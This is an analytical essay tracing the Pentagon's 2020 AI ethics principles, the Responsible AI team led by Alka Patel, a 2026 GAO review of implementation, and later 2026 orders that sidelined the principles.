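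Google's later history gives Shanahan's claim little support, and his "maybe" was about as strong as the evidence allows. Google's 2018 principles ruled out developing AI for weapons. Defense One (2025) reported that when Google dropped its ban on harmful uses in February 2025, five years after the Pentagon's principles became public, it cited a global competition for leadership in AI. That may not have been its real reason, but nothing here suggests that the Pentagon's principles influenced the decision.

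### The reaction in February 2020

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, made the sharpest criticism. She worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", meaning that the Pentagon might be advertising good intentions without changing what it did. She said the word "appropriate" in particular was open to many interpretations. *U.S. military adopts new ethics principles for using AI in war* (2020), an Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times, reported her comments and noted that arms control advocates had wanted stronger restrictions.

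Suchman was right about "appropriate", as the truck example shows. Her broader charge is harder to judge. The Pentagon did want to win over technology companies, and Shanahan said openly that the principles were helping. But wanting a better reputation doesn't prove that the commitments were empty. Keeping the promise to test systems throughout their service lives, for instance, would take a lot of money and time.

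Shanahan defended the broad wording by arguing that specific restrictions could soon become outdated and would handcuff the military. "Tech adapts. Tech evolves," he said. He also argued that the principles set the United States apart from China and Russia, whose military use of AI he considered a threat to human rights and international norms. Broad wording does hold up well as technology changes, but it offers less protection when leaders change because it gives a new leader so little to repeal. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention ethical use, according to Defense One (2026).

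Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond whose work on autonomous weapons the board had cited, was more welcoming. She called adopting principles a good first step and hoped it would encourage international norms, since other countries would take the subject more seriously if the United States did. But she wanted the military to show that it could critically evaluate the huge data sets its systems relied on, and their cybersecurity risks.

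Deasy raised the same concern about data at the briefing. He said the department had to know where its data came from and how people had used it before, or an algorithm might produce unintended results. According to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020), officials promised not to field anything that failed to meet the principles. The first principle concerns responsibility, and officials admitted that they were still working out "who is held responsible" at each stage between writing the software and fielding it.

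## From principles to practice

Esper adopted the principles by memo in February 2020. For them to have any effect, the Pentagon also had to give people the job of applying them and change how it built and bought AI. An organization can easily hire such people without changing its systems. A few months before the memo, CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) had argued that the principles would make a difference only with strong central leadership, support from senior officers and outside groups, and more technical expertise inside the department.

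### An ethicist becomes a team

In September 2019, Shanahan said the center would "hire an ethicist" to help guide the department's use of AI. At the briefing on the principles the following February, he announced someone was now leading the work but wouldn't say who. Within days, Nextgov identified the person as Alka Patel in the story Defense One also ran.

Patel was a lawyer who had been managing director and senior counsel at the Bank of New York Mellon. She had run a Carnegie Mellon University center on risk and regulation, and had spent the second half of 2019 as a research intern at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Lieutenant Commander Arlo Abrahamson, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's spokesman, would not tell Nextgov her title or whether she was the ethicist Shanahan had promised. He said Shanahan had always meant "to hire a team".

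Nothing in Shanahan's quoted words from September suggests a team, so this looks like an explanation after the fact. A team was probably better anyway. Lindsey Sheppard, a fellow at the think tank CSIS, told Nextgov that the work required knowledge of technology, ethics, law and military operations. She said that finding one person with all of it who could also succeed in the Pentagon's bureaucracy was "looking for a unicorn".

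Sheppard was pleased that the center was hiring for ethics but called this only "step one". The next step, she said, was to make sure the team was "empowered to guide and influence AI development and deployment", and she was waiting to see whether the new hires would instead be "effectively sidelined within the bureaucracy". She also wanted them to visit troops in the field and hoped they had "a good travel budget".

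She didn't define "empowered". A fair reading is that the team could get a design changed or a purchase delayed even when a program office in a hurry objected. A team could hold meetings and publish guidance for years without meeting that standard.

### Contracts, committees and champions

The Pentagon buys much of its AI from companies, so contracts were an obvious place to start. Shanahan said in February 2020 that the department was considering using "non-obligatory language in contracts" to ask companies how they planned to follow the principles, Nextgov reported. "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it," he added. The story first ran in FCW, a sister site, according to Route Fifty's *Pentagon outlines AI ethics principles*.

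One argument for starting with voluntary questions was that nobody had yet agreed on how to check, for instance, whether a product was equitable enough. A binding clause that neither side could interpret might have produced little but paperwork. But companies could ignore voluntary questions without losing anything. And if contracts didn't hold vendors to the principles, the Pentagon would have to catch every failure itself to keep its promise not to field anything that fell short.

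Progress was slow. In January 2021, JAIC's *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021* reported that the center "has been working on" adding the principles to its requests for information and proposals, the documents that invite companies to describe or bid on a project. The post included no sample wording and named no contract.

The center had done more on committees and training. In March 2020 Patel's team launched a Responsible AI Subcommittee of about 50 people from all the department's major components, which met monthly to discuss policy and governance. Patel also led a pilot called Responsible AI Champions, in which 15 people from across the center spent nine weeks on lectures, discussions and case studies about applying the principles in their own jobs. They were then supposed to teach their colleagues.

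Mulchandani, the acting director, called the end of the pilot "an inflection point for the JAIC and DoD AI adoption". JAIC cited the pilot's "proven initial success", but the only evidence it offered was good feedback from the participants. It is useful for an office that builds AI to have fifteen people who understand the principles, but to show that the course worked, JAIC would need to point to a project that changed because of it.

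The best example of a change to an actual system was the model card the center wrote for Project Salus, a tool for forecasting supply shortages in the pandemic. A model card is a short document that records how a model was made and what it is for. This small change put part of the "traceable" principle into practice on one project, and the center wanted model cards for all its projects. It was also developing a harms analysis and a risk assessment, and hoped to build checkpoints into the Joint Common Foundation, its cloud platform. That was a clever plan, because developers who used the platform would have met the checks during their normal work.

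### What Patel would and wouldn't tell Vincent

Vincent's Nextgov story that month started from the center's post and added interviews with Patel and with Lamberth of CNAS. Patel planned to expand the Champions program beyond the center in the spring, in a different format. She wanted a network of champions across the department who could advise their own organizations and report back on what future policy should cover. "We are trying to create muscle memory," she said.

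She was also preparing a Responsible AI strategy and implementation document to guide the whole department, but the military services and other components would "need their autonomy" to carry it out with their own resources and workflows. This was realistic because the center had little power over the services. It also meant that a service could fall behind without breaking any rule if it gave the work no money or staff.

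Vincent asked when more concrete policies would appear. Patel said it "would be premature" to discuss details and that her main focus was awareness of the principles and "Responsible AI literacy". She also wouldn't comment on whether her team would grow. She put education first because, she said in the center's post, people had to understand the principles before a policy on them could be "meaningful and impactful". That is sensible up to a point, but almost a year after adopting the principles, the department still had no detailed policy for applying them, and a program manager who ignored them faced few consequences.

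Patel singled out two sections of the new defense authorization law as useful. Section 233 required the defense secretary to set up a board of advisers for the center, whose duties would include advising on ethical matters in the department's development and use of AI. Section 235 required an assessment of the Pentagon's ability to buy AI that was "ethically and responsibly developed". These requirements were new, but neither gave Patel's team the power to veto an AI system.

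The center's new authority to make its own purchases may have mattered more. Until then it had relied on other agencies' contracting offices. In August 2020, for example, the Defense Information Systems Agency awarded the main contract for the Joint Common Foundation, according to the news list that CDAO later kept. An office that writes its own contracts can put the principles in them without persuading anyone else. The same law moved the center up to report to the deputy secretary, who could settle disputes that the center would otherwise lose to the military services.

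Lamberth told Vincent that the center might struggle to buy and field AI quickly while keeping it safe, reliable and secure. She still thought its emphasis on ethics "should not be seen as a constraint", because it gave the United States a chance to lead its allies in setting standards. The center had already started a partnership on military AI with forces from 13 nations.

Her point about allies is a good one and shows that ethics work has benefits, but testing and tracing where data came from still take time. In 2019, CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, by Morgan Dwyer, pointed to a possible "inherent tension" between the principles and the Pentagon's drive to develop software faster. Dwyer wanted the department to decide which trade-offs it would accept and who had the power to settle them. Patel's plans for 2021 didn't answer either question.

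Lamberth called the plans a "good start". She expected bureaucratic resistance to AI in general, which could also affect ethics work. People unfamiliar with AI might be slow to learn the principles, and keen adopters might see them as more bureaucracy. Patel's literacy campaign was aimed at people unfamiliar with AI and had less to offer keen adopters.

### Empowered or sidelined?

For a while the record looked fairly good. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed the principles in a memo and added six "tenets" for putting them into practice, mainly concerning oversight, verification, monitoring and cooperation with allies. In July the center announced a pilot of a Responsible AI procurement process, 17 months after Shanahan first talked about contract language.

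Leishman (2021), in *Alka Patel Steps Down as DOD’s AI Ethics Policy Chief*, reported Patel's departure on October 6, after 20 months in the job. In her farewell message, Patel described her work on the workforce, purchasing, policy and talks with allies, and said she was moving home to Pittsburgh. Nothing Leishman quoted suggests that Patel felt sidelined. But her strategy document was still unpublished when she left, and the successor office did not name Diane Staheli as its lead for Responsible AI until June 1, 2022, almost eight months later.

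The document came out three weeks later as the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. It divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to an office. The CDAO, which had by then absorbed the center, would provide guidance, and the components would do most of the work and find the people and money for it. Patel had described much the same division of labor to Vincent.

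The Pentagon brought the principles into weapons policy in January 2023, when it revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. According to its announcement, the new version requires AI in these systems to be consistent with both the principles and the pathway. This was a real gain because, unlike a training course, a directive is binding on the department. The CDAO followed with a Responsible AI toolkit in November 2023 and, in January 2024, a "bias bounty" to find unknown risks in large language models.

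The best evidence on what happened next comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In October 2026 it published GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon was carrying out Responsible AI. Some of its main findings concern people and meetings, and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarized them:

- The Responsible AI Working Council, the department's permanent forum for this work since May 2021, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components had problems in that time that they thought the council could have helped with.
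- A 2023 memo had authorized 10 Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, one of them for an AI ethicist. Three of the 10 were filled by February 2026, and the office was unlikely to fill the rest.
- In April 2026, 29 of the pathway's 64 lines of effort were incomplete, almost four years after it came out.

The last figure counts easy and hard efforts equally. One of the first efforts the components finished was naming or hiring people to lead their own Responsible AI work, which is much easier than, for example, creating a new way to test software. The figure doesn't show how much difference the other 35 made.

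GAO also asked 10 components about one AI project each, including target recognition software. Four officials said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The uncertainty about monitoring is worrying because the "reliable" principle calls for testing over a system's whole life. According to an Air Force response, companies' proprietary models didn't reveal enough about their data or algorithms, which is a problem for traceability. The Marine Corps reported that it couldn't get Responsible AI tools on classified systems.

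Ten projects are too few to generalize from, given that the department had reported 378 uses of AI, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, most of the officials surveyed said they had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and nine of the 10 components had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Patel and her successors evidently got people who build military AI to think about the principles.

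That is influence, but I wouldn't call it power. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the tenets were "a memo, right, at the end of the day", and that the department had signaled that they should be followed but had not made them an instruction. By Sheppard's test, the team had some influence from 2020 to 2024 but little authority to insist on anything, and since then it has looked closer to sidelined.

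### Are the principles still in force?

The five principles were still formally in force in late 2026. In October, GAO treated them as current policy and described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. The year's two main orders on military AI did not repeal or reword the principles, but both made them easier to ignore.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the first order, a new AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, on January 9. The strategy's "Responsible AI" section is subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" (Department of War, 2026). In it, Hegseth rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services, and told the CDAO to align all existing AI policy with the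 strategy.

The contract clause almost reverses Shanahan's idea. In 2020 the Pentagon wanted to ask companies how they would follow its principles, and by 2026 it wanted to stop them from imposing their own. The clause doesn't contradict the principles, because they are the Pentagon's own commitments. Using badly tested software might be legal but still break the "reliable" principle. If the supplier can't object to a lawful use, the Pentagon has to enforce that higher standard on itself.

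Hegseth also answered Dwyer's earlier question about trade-offs. He wrote that the department had to accept "imperfect alignment" because moving too slowly was the greater risk. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive requirements not set by law. Because the principles come from a memo rather than a law, the board could presumably waive the rules that put them into practice.

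Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called the principles "conspicuously absent" and counted responsible AI among the "blockers" that Hegseth wanted to remove. The principles are absent, but the second claim goes a little beyond the text. Hegseth's list of blockers includes data sharing, contracting and hiring, but doesn't name Responsible AI. It does include testing and certification, which the "reliable" principle requires.

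President Trump issued the other order in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. It does not mention the five principles, but some of its requirements are similar. Military AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and commanders remain accountable for respecting civil liberties and the law. The Defense Innovation Board's draft had also used the word "robust", but the Pentagon's lawyers cut it in 2020.

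The memorandum retains less of other parts of the principles. It forbids "ideological bias", which is a different problem from software mistaking water tankers for missile launchers. It calls for staff who understand AI's limitations but has no equivalent of the principles' promise to keep data sources and methods open to audit.

In the memorandum, Trump also orders the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 and bring all its other relevant policies into line. If the revision drops the 2023 requirement on AI in weapons, the principles will lose their strongest backing in the systems where they matter most, even if no one formally repeals them. The principles date from Trump's first term, which may have helped protect them, but it is at least as likely that they constrain the Pentagon too little to be worth repealing.

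### Who is responsible for them now?

The 2022 pathway gives the office that used to be the CDAO the formal lead on adopting AI, including the principles, while the components carry out their own parts of the work. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office down the hierarchy, placing it under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). His stated aim was to drive the adoption of AI. If Lamberth was right that reporting to the deputy secretary gave the center visibility and momentum, its successor has probably lost some of both.

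On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The office's head, Cameron Stanley, described the change as a sign of where the department was going. Existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Renaming the office doesn't cancel the ethics principles, which the announcement didn't mention.

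The public can't tell who, if anyone, now has Patel's old job. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reported on November 24 that the office's website now named only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. An anonymous source suggested to her that several senior posts were empty, and Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't give her an up-to-date account of the office's structure or leadership. Her story is mainly about who runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and intelligence, and doesn't discuss the Responsible AI staff.

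GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the working council a charter and address the shortage of Responsible AI staff. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had carried out neither by October 22. The Pentagon didn't answer NPR's question about when it would do so.
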